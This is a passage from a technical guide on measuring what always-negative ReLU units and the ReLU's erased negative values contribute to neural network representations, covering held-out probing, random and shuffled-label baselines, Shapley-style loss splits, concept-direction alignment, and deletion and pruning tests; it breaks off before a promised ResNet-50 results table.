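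Probe accuracy needs to be measured on held-out data, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels in a layer with many more units than examples. In *Probing the Probes*, a logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts, but its average accuracy on new images was 81 percent. Examples from the same text or video must stay on the same side of the split. *Refit the Probe* splits whole sequences 80 to 20 into training and test sets before separating them into positions, so no sequence has positions in both sets.

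**Equal numbers of units.** A probe can score higher just because it reads more units. If 600 units are silent and 400 are live, the analyst can draw several random sets of 400 silent units and average the results. To compare all units with the live units alone, *Conditional probing* (2021) fills the missing places with zeros, so both probes have the same input size. But zeros add no noise, so the probe that reads all units may still overfit more. Filling the places with the silent units' values from other randomly chosen examples gives both probes the same amount of noise.

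Even a fair comparison cannot rule out that a probe is detecting something that merely appears alongside the concept. *Probing the Probes* trained a second set of probes with no examples of the target concept, using as positives images that an ordinary probe had wrongly classified as containing it. These probes still averaged 74 percent, only 7 points below the ordinary ones.

### When silent units cannot add anything

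Sometimes the weights alone show that the silent units' pre-activations add no information to those of the live units. In a layer with d inputs, if d of the live units have linearly independent weight vectors, their pre-activations determine all the inputs. Each silent unit's pre-activation is then an exact weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. In the example, d is 2 and the live units' weight vectors are (0, 2) and (1, 1), which are independent.

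Many language models have four units in such a layer for every input dimension. If 70 percent of them are silent, as in the worst layers of OPT, there are still 1.2 live units per input dimension, which can be enough to determine the input. In Norton's Pong agents, the layer had 3,136 input dimensions and as few as three of its 64 units were alive. Three units cannot determine the input, so the silent units may well hold information that the live ones don't.

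An analyst can check a real layer by computing the rank of the live units' weight matrix, which is the number of linearly independent weight vectors it contains. If adding the silent units' weights does not raise the rank, the silent units' pre-activations add no information for a linear probe beyond what the live units' pre-activations contain. A probe trained on limited data may still do slightly better with the silent units included, because one silent unit's pre-activation can equal a combination of hundreds of live pre-activations that the probe would otherwise have to learn. This argument applies only to pre-activations, because the ReLU sets the live units' negative values to zero.

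### Comparison with random weights

Because random weights also produce gaps, a gap is evidence of learning only if it is larger than they would give. Let δ be the vector of differences between the two groups' mean inputs. A unit with weight vector w has the gap w·δ, and if w points in a random direction, the expected squared gap is

|w|²|δ|²/d

where |w| and |δ| are the lengths of the vectors. To see why, take any d perpendicular directions. The squared cosines of their angles with δ add up to 1, so their average is 1/d.

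Dividing a unit's squared gap by this expected value gives an excess ratio:

excess = d (w·δ)² / (|w|²|δ|²)

The ratio averages 1 for random directions and has a maximum of d, which it reaches only if w is parallel to δ. It does not depend on the scale of the weights. In the example, δ is (1, 0) because the two groups differ in stripes but not in setting. Unit 1 has weights (2, 0). Its expected squared gap is 2 and its actual squared gap is 4, so its ratio is 2. Unit 3 has weights (1, 1) and a ratio of exactly 1, so its squared gap is no larger than the average for a random direction.

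Unit 1's ratio is the highest possible with two inputs, but it is still weak evidence because about one random direction in seven would give a ratio above 1.9. The test is much more informative with hundreds of inputs. The ratio for random weights then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so about 5 percent of random units have a ratio above 3.84 and about 1 percent have one above 6.63.

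This formula needs a correction for always-negative units because they are not a random sample. A unit is more likely to be always negative if its weights point away from the mean input. If δ partly points along the mean input, the gaps of these units will therefore tend to have the same sign, even with random weights. In a layer like the one for Space Invaders, where the formula predicts that 0.2 percent of units start dead, the squared component of those units' weights along the mean is about ten times its usual size. If δ is at 45 degrees to the mean, their expected squared gap is more than five times |w|²|δ|²/d.

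The analyst can avoid this problem with a simulation. They draw many random weight vectors and biases from the distribution used to initialise the layer, run the same inputs through them and keep only the units whose pre-activations are negative on every example. The excess ratios of these random silent units are the ratios to expect without learning.

A larger gap than in this comparison suggests that the unit learned something about the concept, but the updates that pushed the unit below zero could also have enlarged the gap. Checkpoints from before the unit died can help separate the two explanations.

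The random silent units can also serve as a baseline for probes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what all the available information can predict:

recovered fraction = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For silent units, the floor could be the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random silent units, and the ceiling could be the accuracy of a probe on the whole previous layer. If the probes reach 90 percent on the real silent units, 88 percent on the random ones and 95 percent on the previous layer, the recovered fraction is 2/7, or about 29 percent, which is far less impressive than the 90 percent accuracy alone.

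Garg's results show that floors can be surprisingly high. An earlier study trained a probe to predict whether each square of an Othello board was black, white or empty, using the activations of a language model trained on the game. The probe was right 74 percent of the time. A predictor that knew only which player had placed each disc, and ignored later flips, was right 80 percent of the time.

### Shuffled labels and many units

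Comparing a unit with random weights leaves open whether its gap could be an accident of the sample. To test this, an analyst keeps the pre-activations as they are, shuffles the labels among the examples and measures the gap again. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap arises when the labels have nothing to do with the examples. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

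where gaps of either sign count by their size. The added 1s represent the real labelling and prevent a p-value of zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If several examples come from the same text and share a label, the shuffle must move whole texts.

The example has only four photographs, one of each kind, which is too few to pass this test. Two of the six ways to label two photographs as striped give unit 1 a gap of 2 or −2, so unit 1 has a p-value of 1/3 even though it separates the photographs perfectly.

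With a very large dataset the problem is the opposite, since tiny gaps easily reach significance. With 10,000 examples in each group, a gap of 0.06 standard deviations can be statistically significant even after correcting for 1,000 tests, but the best threshold on that unit would classify only 51 percent of examples correctly. This figure assumes that z is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. Under that assumption, and with groups of equal size, the best threshold classifies a fraction Φ(gap / (2 × standard deviation)) correctly.

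Without such a correction, testing 1,000 silent units at the 5 percent level will produce about 50 false positives if none of them has a true gap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. The paper tested many combinations of layer and direction on 300 film reviews, and some correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5 percent significance level.

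According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these results. The paper also describes a harder case, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Shuffling the labels cannot detect this, because the randomised network also responds to the difference between the two groups. An analyst therefore needs to compare the effect with results from both shuffled labels and a randomised network.

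The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of units. For 1,000 units, the cut-off for the excess ratio rises from 3.84 to about 16. This is stricter than necessary when many units respond to the same things. Shuffled labels offer a less wasteful method:

1. Shuffle the labels and compute the standardised gap of every silent unit.
2. Record only the largest of these gaps, ignoring signs.
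3. Repeat this 999 times and find the value that only 5 percent of the recorded maxima exceed.
4. Accept the units whose real standardised gap is larger than that value.

If no unit has a true gap, the chance of accepting even one is about 5 percent. Similar units tend to reach their largest values in the same shuffles, so the cut-off accounts for their similarity.

This procedure finds units with a gap, whether or not other units carry the same information. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* instead tests for information that the rest of the layer lacks. Its method, CUTTIE, predicts both the target and a unit's value from all the other units and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It tests the whole layer first, then splits it into clusters of similar units and continues only within clusters that pass.

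In a simulation with known answers, some units responded to patterns that only occurred alongside the relevant ones. When the sample was large, testing each unit separately with a Bonferroni correction accepted such units in nearly every run, while CUTTIE kept the rate of false results near 5 percent. In another simulation, pairs of units detected patterns with a correlation of 0.9. Reliably finding the individual units took at least 2,000 examples, but CUTTIE located almost every pair with as few as 200.

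CUTTIE discards any unit with a constant value, so an analyst who wants to use it on always-negative units must give it their pre-activations. If the live units already determine all the inputs, CUTTIE will correctly find no unique information in any always-negative unit, however large the gap.

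## Measuring what the ReLU removes

The ReLU sets an always-negative unit to zero on every example, but it also removes the negative values of units that are positive on other examples. Either loss can make a concept harder to decode after the ReLU. Comparing a probe trained before the ReLU with one trained after it measures the total loss but doesn't show how much each kind of unit contributes, because both kinds can hold the same information.

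### The four-unit network after the ReLU

In the four-unit network, c is 1 for striped photographs, t is 1 for indoor ones, and the pre-activations are 2c − 3, 2t − 1, c + t − 1 and −t − 1. The ReLU turns them into these outputs:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, outdoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, indoors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped, outdoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
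| Striped, indoors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Gap before the ReLU** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **0** |
| **Gap after the ReLU** | **0** | **0** | **0.5** | **0** |

The ReLU reduces the squared length of the gap vector from 5 to 0.25. Unit 1 accounts for 4 of the 4.75 lost, or 84 percent, and unit 3 for the other 0.75. Unit 3 is alive, since it fires on striped indoor photographs, but the ReLU raises its value on plain outdoor photographs from −1 to 0, which halves its gap.

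The ReLU removes the whole gap between an always-negative unit's mean activations on striped and plain photographs, but a live unit's gap can shrink, stay the same or grow. For example, a unit that is at 0 on every plain photograph, at 2 on half of the striped ones and at −2 on the other half has a gap of 0 before the ReLU and 1 after it. If an analyst compares only the layer's total gap before and after the ReLU, such gains in live units can hide the losses in always-negative ones.

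Plain outdoor and striped outdoor photographs now produce the same four zeros. No classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart, so any classifier gets at most one of the two kinds right. The best possible accuracy therefore falls from 100 to 75 percent, which a probe reaches by labeling a photograph striped only when unit 3 fires.

### Why the loss has no single owner

Opening unit 1, which means replacing its ReLU by the identity, makes it output −3 for plain photographs and −1 for striped ones. A threshold at −2 then classifies every photograph correctly. But opening unit 3 instead works just as well. Unit 2's output equals t, so a probe can subtract it from unit 3's value:

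(c + t − 1) − t = c − 1

Opening unit 2 or unit 4 restores nothing, because each has the same pre-activation for both kinds of outdoor photograph.

Accuracy falls by 25 points only when the ReLU erases both unit 1 and unit 3. Opening either unit recovers all 25 points, and opening the other then adds nothing. The gain measured for unit 1 therefore depends on whether unit 3 is already open.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each unit's contribution over all possible orders of opening the units. Unit 1 contributes 25 points when it comes before unit 3 and 0 when it comes after, so its share is (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5 points. Unit 3's share is also 12.5, and units 2 and 4 get 0. The shares always add up to the total loss, but opening units in this network never changes accuracy by 12.5 points.

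The Shapley split can be the same when both units are necessary as it is in the four-unit network, where either one is enough. An example is a layer with only two units, zₐ = c + t − 3 and z_b = c + 2t − 2.5. Unit a is always negative, and unit b fires only on striped indoor photographs. A linear probe gets 75 percent after the ReLU, and still gets 75 percent with only unit a or only unit b open. With both open it gets 100 percent, because 2zₐ − z_b = c − 3.5. The split is again 12.5 points each, so it should always be reported with the accuracies used to compute it.

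Duplicate units also change a unit-by-unit split. If the four-unit network had a second copy of unit 3, then unit 1, unit 3 and the copy would get 8.3 points each. Treating all the live units as one group keeps the always-negative units' share at 12.5 points. Grouping also keeps the calculation feasible, since a layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of open units, while two groups have four.

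### The opening procedure

1. Run the dataset through the network, store every pre-activation, and sort the units into always-negative and live.
2. Build four versions of the layer's values, as in the table below.
3. Train a new linear probe on each version, using the same training examples and settings, and measure its accuracy on the same held-out examples.
4. Divide the loss between the two groups.

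| Version | Always-negative units | Live units | Accuracy in the four-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the ReLU | 0 | max(0, z) | A₀ = 75% |
| Always-negative units open | z | max(0, z) | A₁ = 100% |
| Negative side of live units open | 0 | z | A₂ = 100% |
| Both open | z | z | A₃ = 100% |

Opening both groups gives back the original pre-activations, so A₃ is also the accuracy before the ReLU. The total loss is A₃ − A₀, and the two parts are:

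always-negative units = ½[(A₁ − A₀) + (A₃ − A₂)]

live units = ½[(A₂ − A₀) + (A₃ − A₁)]

The two differences in the first formula are worth reporting separately. A₁ − A₀ is what the silent units would add to the layer's actual output, and A₃ − A₂ is what they add once the live units' negative values are also available. These differences are 25 and 0 points in the four-unit network, and 0 and 25 points in the two-unit layer.

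Reusing an old probe can make the measured loss too small or too large. A probe trained on the outputs has only received zeros from unit 1, so it hasn't learned to use that unit. If its weight on unit 1 is zero, its accuracy stays at 75 percent when the unit's pre-activations are let through, and the unit appears to hold no information. A probe trained on the pre-activations might instead classify a photograph as striped if unit 1 is above −2. Applied to the outputs, it classifies every photograph as striped, because 0 is above −2, and its accuracy of 50 percent doubles the apparent loss.

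Opening silent units gives the probe more inputs that vary, so the closed units should hold values from other random examples instead of zeros, as in the earlier probe comparison. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the held-out examples and recomputing all four accuracies on each resample, since the same difficult photographs affect all four.

A₃ − A₀ can also be negative, as at the first ReLU in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. If the concept is present only at −1 and 0, a single threshold detects it perfectly both before and after the ReLU. If the concept is present only at −1 and 1, no single threshold detects it perfectly on either side. But a probe that receives both the output max(0, z) and the erased part max(0, −z) can detect it from their sum, which is 1 when the concept is present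 and 0 when it is absent.

In a variant of this procedure, the analyst keeps a live unit's output instead of replacing it with z, and gives the probe the erased part as an extra input. The probe can then reconstruct z by subtraction and still use the nonlinearity that the ReLU introduced. With enough data, extra inputs can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so the variant isolates what the outputs lack. The two versions are equivalent for an always-negative unit, because its output is zero and its erased part is −z.

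### Agreement between concept directions

A probe trained in one setting may fail in another, even if the concept is still readable in each setting separately. Before the ReLU, stripes change the four-unit network's values by (2, 0, 1, 0) both indoors and outdoors. After the ReLU, stripes change the values by (0, 0, 1, 0) indoors and have no effect outdoors.

Yang and colleagues define the abstraction score, α, as the cosine between the concept vectors of two settings. In their example of shape and colour, u_red runs from the average red circle to the average red square, and u_blue does the same for blue objects. In the four-unit network, the score for stripes is 1 before the ReLU and undefined after it, because the ReLU reduces the outdoor vector to length zero.

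They also derive what the score means for a probe. If a probe learns shape from red objects and an analyst recentres it for blue ones, its error on blue objects is approximately

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / (2σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the blue objects' values along the probe's direction, within each shape. If the two blue averages are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3 percent at α = 1 and about 7 percent at α = 0.74.

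Their attenuation law concerns what an activation function does to α at a fixed moment in training. It rests on three assumptions:

- The layer is infinitely wide.
- Across units, the pre-activations for any set of examples follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, as they do in a wide layer with random weights.
- The two factors are symmetric, so that swapping squares with circles everywhere, or red with blue, leaves the inner products between examples unchanged.

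Under these assumptions, ReLU, leaky ReLU and erf (an S-shaped function) cannot increase the size of α or change its sign.

The simplest case, with one example of each class, shows why. Let the similarity of two examples be the cosine of the angle between their vectors of pre-activations. Write s for the similarity of two examples that share only their shape, k for two that share only their colour, and o for two that share neither. Multiplying out the two concept vectors gives

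α = (s − o) / (1 − k)

In a very wide layer, the ReLU changes each similarity ρ to

g(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ] / π

The slope of this curve is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which rises from 0 at ρ = −1 to 1 at ρ = 1. Examples that share neither factor are normally the least similar, so o is at most k, and s is at most 1. The numerator therefore covers a lower, less steep part of the curve than the denominator, so the ReLU shrinks it by a larger factor and α falls. For example, if s and k are 0.5 and o is 0, then α is 1 before the ReLU. After the ReLU, s and k are 0.609 and o is 0.318, so α is 0.291/0.391 = 0.74.

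Erf's curve gets steeper only for positive similarities, so the full proof uses a different argument. Yang and colleagues write each function's curve as a constant plus positive multiples of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. The constant cancels because concept vectors are differences. Yang and colleagues then show that no single power can raise the size of α, so a sum of powers with positive weights can't either.

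A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope ω. Its inner products are the sum of ω times those before the activation function and (1 − ω)² times those after an ordinary ReLU. In the example, α is 0.75 at ω = 0.01 and about 0.8 at ω = 0.1, both still below 1.

A lower α means that concept directions agree less between settings, but it does not by itself show that the ReLU erased the concept. A leaky ReLU also lowers α, even though any positive slope lets an analyst recover every pre-activation exactly. *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning* likewise argues that a leaky ReLU preserves more information than a ReLU.

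The law also does not determine how training affects networks with each activation function. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained small networks to sort four random clusters of points into two classes. They compared ReLU with tanh, another S-shaped function, using a score equivalent to α. The tanh networks learned more closely aligned concept directions. During training, groupings that the task did not require became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks. Alleman and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU's one-sided gradient, which lets each unit learn only from the inputs on which it fires, so that different units specialise in different inputs. In these networks, lower alignment went with more information about the input.

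### When half the units are silent

The attenuation law covers the whole layer and doesn't separate silent units from live ones. But the attenuation depends strongly on the offset (the length of the mean input divided by the inputs' spread), which also determines how many units start out always negative.

Suppose a very wide layer has random weights and no biases. It receives the four kinds of photograph, and stripes and setting contribute equally and independently to its inputs, so α is 1 before the ReLU. Let G = offset²/(1 + offset²) be the common part of the inner products. Then s and k both equal G, and o equals 2G − 1. A fraction arcsin(G)/π of the units are negative on all four photographs, and the same fraction are positive on all four.

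| Offset | Always-negative units | Squared length of the stripes vector kept | α after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 17% | 39% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 36% | 45% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 46% | 49% | 0.97 |

The layer with no silent units loses the most length and agreement. Every unit in it is positive on some photographs and negative on others, so all of its losses come from live units. At an offset of 10, almost half the units are silent, but most of the rest are positive on every photograph, so the ReLU leaves their values unchanged.

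At a very large offset, each pre-activation's shift is much larger than its signal. About half the units are always negative and output zero, while the rest are always positive and keep their whole signal. The inner product of two concept vectors is a sum over units, and dropping a random half of a very large number of terms halves the sum. Each vector's squared length also halves, so the product of the two lengths halves too. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the lengths, so the angle stays the same.

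The formula for the ReLU's inner products gives the same result. If q is the average product of two examples' pre-activations across units, and q_d is the average square for one example, the average product of their outputs is

q/2 + (1/2π)[√(q_d² − q²) − q arccos(q/q_d)]

As the shared shift grows, all the examples become similar and q approaches q_d. Near q = q_d, the bracket is proportional to (1 − q/q_d)^(3/2). The differences that make up a concept vector are proportional to 1 − q/q_d, which shrinks more slowly, so only the q/2 term matters in this limit.

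Always-negative units can therefore shorten the representation vectors without changing the angles between them. In this limit they also don't reduce a probe's accuracy, because the distance between the class averages and the spread within each class both shrink by a factor of √2, and the probe's error depends on their ratio.

The match to real layers varies. The formula in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* gives lower dead fractions than the table, because with thousands of examples a unit has more chances to fire. GPT-2 activations, with an offset below 1, are far from the limit. The inputs in Norton's Pong experiments are well within the range where the limit could apply to random weights, but it no longer describes those layers after training. Few units survive, and they are not a random half, so the layer could easily lose both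 length and angle.

### Replacing GELU by the identity

Yang and colleagues tested the practical side of their law in two models that use GELU. They measured concept directions in the values a block adds to the residual stream together with the stream itself. Then they replaced GELU with the identity function in that one block, reran the model and repeated the measurement.

The first model was DINOv3, a vision model with 24 blocks, which processed 4,000 pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres. Removing GELU from a block increased or preserved the agreement between shape directions at every layer.

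One experiment tested 18 concepts in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Each concept was a pair of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 pairs of translated words. Removing only the nonlinear part of the gate in the final block raised the average cosine between the word pairs' difference vectors from 0.207 to 0.242, and the cosine rose for all 18 concepts. The average accuracy of probes trained on 40 of the word pairs and tested on the other 40 rose from 94.4 to 95.3 percent, and accuracy fell for only one concept.

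The gain in agreement is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Each test set contains 80 words, so each word changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. The average accuracy gain is less than one word per concept, and the only decline, from 85.0 to 83.8 percent for French and Spanish, is one word.

This experiment also does not isolate always-negative units, because it changes both the negative and positive sides of every neuron in the block, including neurons that are often active. The identity passes negative values at full strength, whereas GELU shrinks them, and this can increase the block's contribution relative to the rest of the residual stream. Applying the identity first only to neurons whose gate is never positive, and then only to the negative side of the other neurons, would show where the improvement comes from.

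### Trained and untrained networks compared

A ReLU can remove a great deal from a layer even when none of its units is always negative. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives evidence of this from small networks that represent twice as many features as they have neurons. Each feature is either on or off and has its own direction in the layer. The pre-activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are on, and the output layer has to identify those features from the values after the ReLU.

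The experiment compared the network's own readout with linear probes fitted to the values before or after the ReLU. Each readout's score was the largest number of active features at which it correctly identified the complete set at least 95 percent of the time, so one level is one additional feature. The trained networks in the table minimised the fourth power of their errors.

| Neurons | Trained: lead of the probe before the ReLU | Untrained: lead of the probe before the ReLU | Untrained: lead of the probe after the ReLU |
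|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 levels | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 6.55 | 2.30 |
| 400 | −0.60 | 10.90 | 2.60 |

All leads are measured against the network's own readout, which uses the ReLU's outputs. In the untrained networks, a probe fitted to those same outputs also beats the readout, so part of the lead before the ReLU doesn't come from erased values. Subtracting the last column gives a rough estimate of the loss caused by the ReLU, which is 1.45 levels at 50 neurons and 8.30 at 400.

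Always-negative units can't explain this loss. Without a bias, a neuron can fire on a single active feature if its weight for that feature is positive, so it is silent on every input only if all its weights are zero or negative. If random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, a neuron with 100 features has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of this. Almost all the loss comes from the negative values of live units, so probes before and after the ReLU would show a large difference even though always-negative units contribute nothing to it.

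In the trained networks the lead is at most a quarter of a level, and at 400 neurons the network's own readout outperforms the pre-ReLU probe. An earlier version of the paper reported a lead of a full level in trained networks. Borobia and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding that their search for a decision threshold had left out the default value it was meant to improve on.

In the 400-neuron networks, a poorly fitted probe also made it look as if the ReLU had removed information. The network's own readout beat the probe fitted to the same outputs by 2.00 levels. The probe could have represented that exact readout, but the fitting procedure failed to find it. Comparing only the probes fitted before and after the ReLU would suggest a loss of about 1.4 levels, yet the network's readout of the ReLU's outputs beat even the probe fitted before the ReLU. Where a network already has a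 linear readout of the concept, an analyst should score it alongside the probes and use the better result to estimate how much information the outputs contain.

In a more direct test, the ReLU's effect on trained networks looks less negligible. Borobia and colleagues estimated how many features could be active before no linear rule could detect a given feature in every case. With 50 neurons, the ReLU lowered this limit by 0.87 levels in trained networks and 2.03 in untrained ones. With 100 neurons, the drop was 4.33 levels in untrained networks, but the sampling method could not measure the change in trained ones. The limit depends on the worst case, so it can fall without much effect on typical inputs.

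Networks trained on squared errors gave a third outcome, in which neither the network's readout nor the probe on the outputs reached 95 percent at any number of active features. The decoder comparison gives no information about the ReLU in these networks, because a loss of zero is meaningful only if the concept was readable to begin with.

### Where negative values do pass on

Kong and colleagues also studied which neurons' negative values matter most in language models with SiLU or GELU, and what the models use them for.

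They ranked each layer's neurons by the Wasserstein distance between their standardised pre-activations and a normal distribution. This distance measures how far one distribution has to be moved to turn it into the other. They took the 1 percent of neurons farthest from normal and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. One control did the same to randomly chosen neurons. The other did it to the neurons closest to normal, adding more of them until perplexity had risen by about as much as in the main test. That required 40 percent of each layer's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50 percent in Mistral 7B and 20 percent in Qwen3 8B.

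The table gives the results of a grammar test in which the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect version of a sentence, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Most unusual 1% | Random 1% | Matched for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

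In Llama and Mistral, erasing the negative values of a few neurons lowered scores on this test almost to chance, while the matched control raised them slightly. Scores on a broader grammar test fell much less, from 81.2 to 77.5 percent in Llama. On eight tests of other abilities, the matched control did more harm in Llama, raising the average error by about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the erasure. In Qwen, the erasure did more harm than the matched control on four of the eight non-grammar tests, so the link to grammar is less specific in that model.

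A neuron in the smaller model Pythia 1.4B shows how negative values can separate words. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens with similar inputs that the neuron mapped far apart. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was more negative than the other. GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 and −3 into about −0.004, so the next layer still receives different values. A ReLU would turn both into zero.

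They also compared four changes to the activation function of the most unusual neurons:

- Zeroing the negative side caused the damage described above.
- Making the positive side exactly linear, as in a ReLU, had very little effect.
- Zeroing the positive side did more harm than zeroing the negative side.
- Reversing the sign of the negative outputs did the most harm at 2 percent of neurons, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277.

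Reversing the sign keeps the size of every output, so a change in the scale used by later normalisation layers is unlikely to explain the damage. But it moves each output twice as far from its original value as zeroing does, and in a direction that was absent when the later weights were trained. The perplexity of 2,277 shows how strongly the trained model relies on these signs, but it doesn't measure how much information the negative values contain, because nobody retrained the later layers on the reversed values.

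This difference between reliance and information limits what the study implies for ReLU networks, where training is also less likely to shape the negative values. Kong and colleagues also found unusual distributions in the ReLU model OPT, but with less structure below zero than in the GELU model Pythia. In Pythia, erasing the negative values harmed grammar more later in training, as the neurons' distributions became more unusual. A ReLU unit that is always negative receives no gradient that could develop its negative values in this way. If letting those values through improves a probe, the pre-activations contain information that the rest of the network has not learned to use.

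## Testing the result by deleting or reviving the neurons

Deleting an always-negative unit must leave every output on the dataset unchanged, so any change means the unit was wrongly counted as always negative. The test can't show whether the unit's pre-activation tracks a concept such as stripes, because the outputs stay the same either way. To find out whether the network could use the negative values, an analyst has to let them through the ReLU, and most ways of doing so also change something else.

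### The deletion test

1. Run the dataset through the network and save the final outputs.
2. Set the output of every listed unit to zero after the ReLU, run the dataset again and compare the outputs example by example. Accuracy is too coarse a measure here, because outputs can change without changing which answer scores highest.
3. Rebuild the network without the units, leaving out their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, and compare again.

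Step 2 replaces zeros with zeros, so the outputs should match exactly if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order. Step 3 makes the layers narrower, which can change the order of addition, so tiny rounding differences are normal. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) gives a formal version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. It adds that if the gradient was zero before the removal, it stays zero for the remaining weights.

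A larger difference in step 2 points to an error. The program may have recorded z before batch normalisation, although the ReLU receives the normalised value, or the counting rule may have included units that occasionally fire. Restoring half of the listed units at a time quickly locates the ones responsible.

The test can also pass when the count is wrong, because deleting a unit that fires often changes almost nothing if its outgoing weights are close to zero. A more sensitive version keeps the unit and replaces its outgoing weights with large random numbers. A unit that never fires always outputs zero, so the new weights leave the network's outputs unchanged, but if the unit fires even weakly, the outputs change visibly.

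Some papers call a unit dead if its output never varies, even if that output is positive. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), a dead neuron is one that has lost all its incoming weights, so it always outputs max(0, b), where b is its bias. If b is 0.5 and the outgoing weight is 2, the next unit receives a constant 1. Deleting the neuron is then harmless only if 1 is added to the next unit's bias. A unit that is always negative before the ReLU outputs zero, so it can be deleted without adjusting any biases.

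Hekal and colleagues deleted the silent units, 41.6 percent of the total, from their image-storing networks. This removed 70.3 percent of the parameters, because deleting a unit also deletes the weights into and out of it, and made decoding twice as fast. As a control, they removed the same number of units from each layer but chose those with the smallest outgoing weights. This lowered image quality from 23.98 to 21.29 decibels on a standard scale, so the effect on quality depended on which units were removed, not just how many.

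### When deletion does change something

New data can activate the unit. In the original stripes example, suppose a photograph raises unit A's first input to 2. The unit's pre-activation is then 2 × 2 − 1 − 2 = 1, so its output is also 1. If its outgoing weight is 5, deleting the unit lowers the next unit's pre-activation by 5. The deletion may not make the answer worse, because the outgoing weight stopped being updated when the unit became inactive and may be wrong for the current network.

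Fine-tuning can also revive a dead unit, but not a deleted one. Hekal and colleagues followed inactive units through 18 training runs with a related activation function, which outputs zero for inputs outside a band around zero. Some units became active again, but never in the first layer, whose inputs are fixed. Until a unit revives, deleting it usually doesn't affect how the other weights train. An exception is the perpendicularity penalty in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, which acts on the weight vectors of live and dead units together, so deleting a dead unit changes the updates of its neighbours.

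A simple measure of revival is the recovery rate that Chaudhry and colleagues use for sparse autoencoders:

recovery rate = (units silent in one window and active in the next) / (units silent in the first window)

Each of their windows covers 10,000 training steps and 10 to 50 million tokens. They note that units for rare features often look dead in a single batch, then seem to revive when the feature next occurs. Running the old weights on the new data shows whether a unit really revived. If it fires with the old weights too, it was never dead.

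**Normalisation across units** can make a correct deletion change the outputs even on the original data. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's weighted sums and divides by their standard deviation. Take a layer of three units:

| | Silent unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| After normalisation | −1.36 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
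| After the ReLU, silent unit deleted first | – | 0 | 1 |

With all three units, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.94. Without the silent first unit, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the second unit's normalised value falls to −1 and that unit goes silent too. Zeroing the first unit after the ReLU avoids this, because the normalisation still includes its weighted sum. An analyst who finds no change in step 2 but a clear one in step 3 should look for normalisation before suspecting an error in the count. In such a network, pruning a silent unit can remove only its outgoing weights, because the normalisation still depends on its incoming weights and bias.

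### Pruning units as they die

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues turned the deletion test into a way of shrinking networks. Their method, Demon Pruning, encourages neurons to die during training and removes them every 1,000 steps. It relies mainly on a penalty on the scale γ in batch normalisation, which computes

z = γ × (standardised weighted sum) + β

If the largest standardised sum is 4 and β is −0.5, the largest z is 3.5 when γ is 1. When γ is 0.1, the largest z is −0.1, so the neuron is always negative. Its concept gap shrinks in proportion, as it does under weight decay. The penalty does not apply to β, because a negative β helps to kill the neuron. The penalty's strength rises early in training and then fades so that the remaining neurons can recover. The method also adds a little random noise to the weights of live neurons, which pushes some neurons from near zero to below zero.

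The check for dead neurons uses 512 training examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neuron that is silent on 512 independent examples could still fire on up to 0.6 percent of all examples. But in a test on smaller photographs, the number of neurons silent on 512 examples closely followed the number silent on the whole training set.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The last column gives the best accuracy among the other tested methods that remove whole neurons, at about the same fraction of weights removed.

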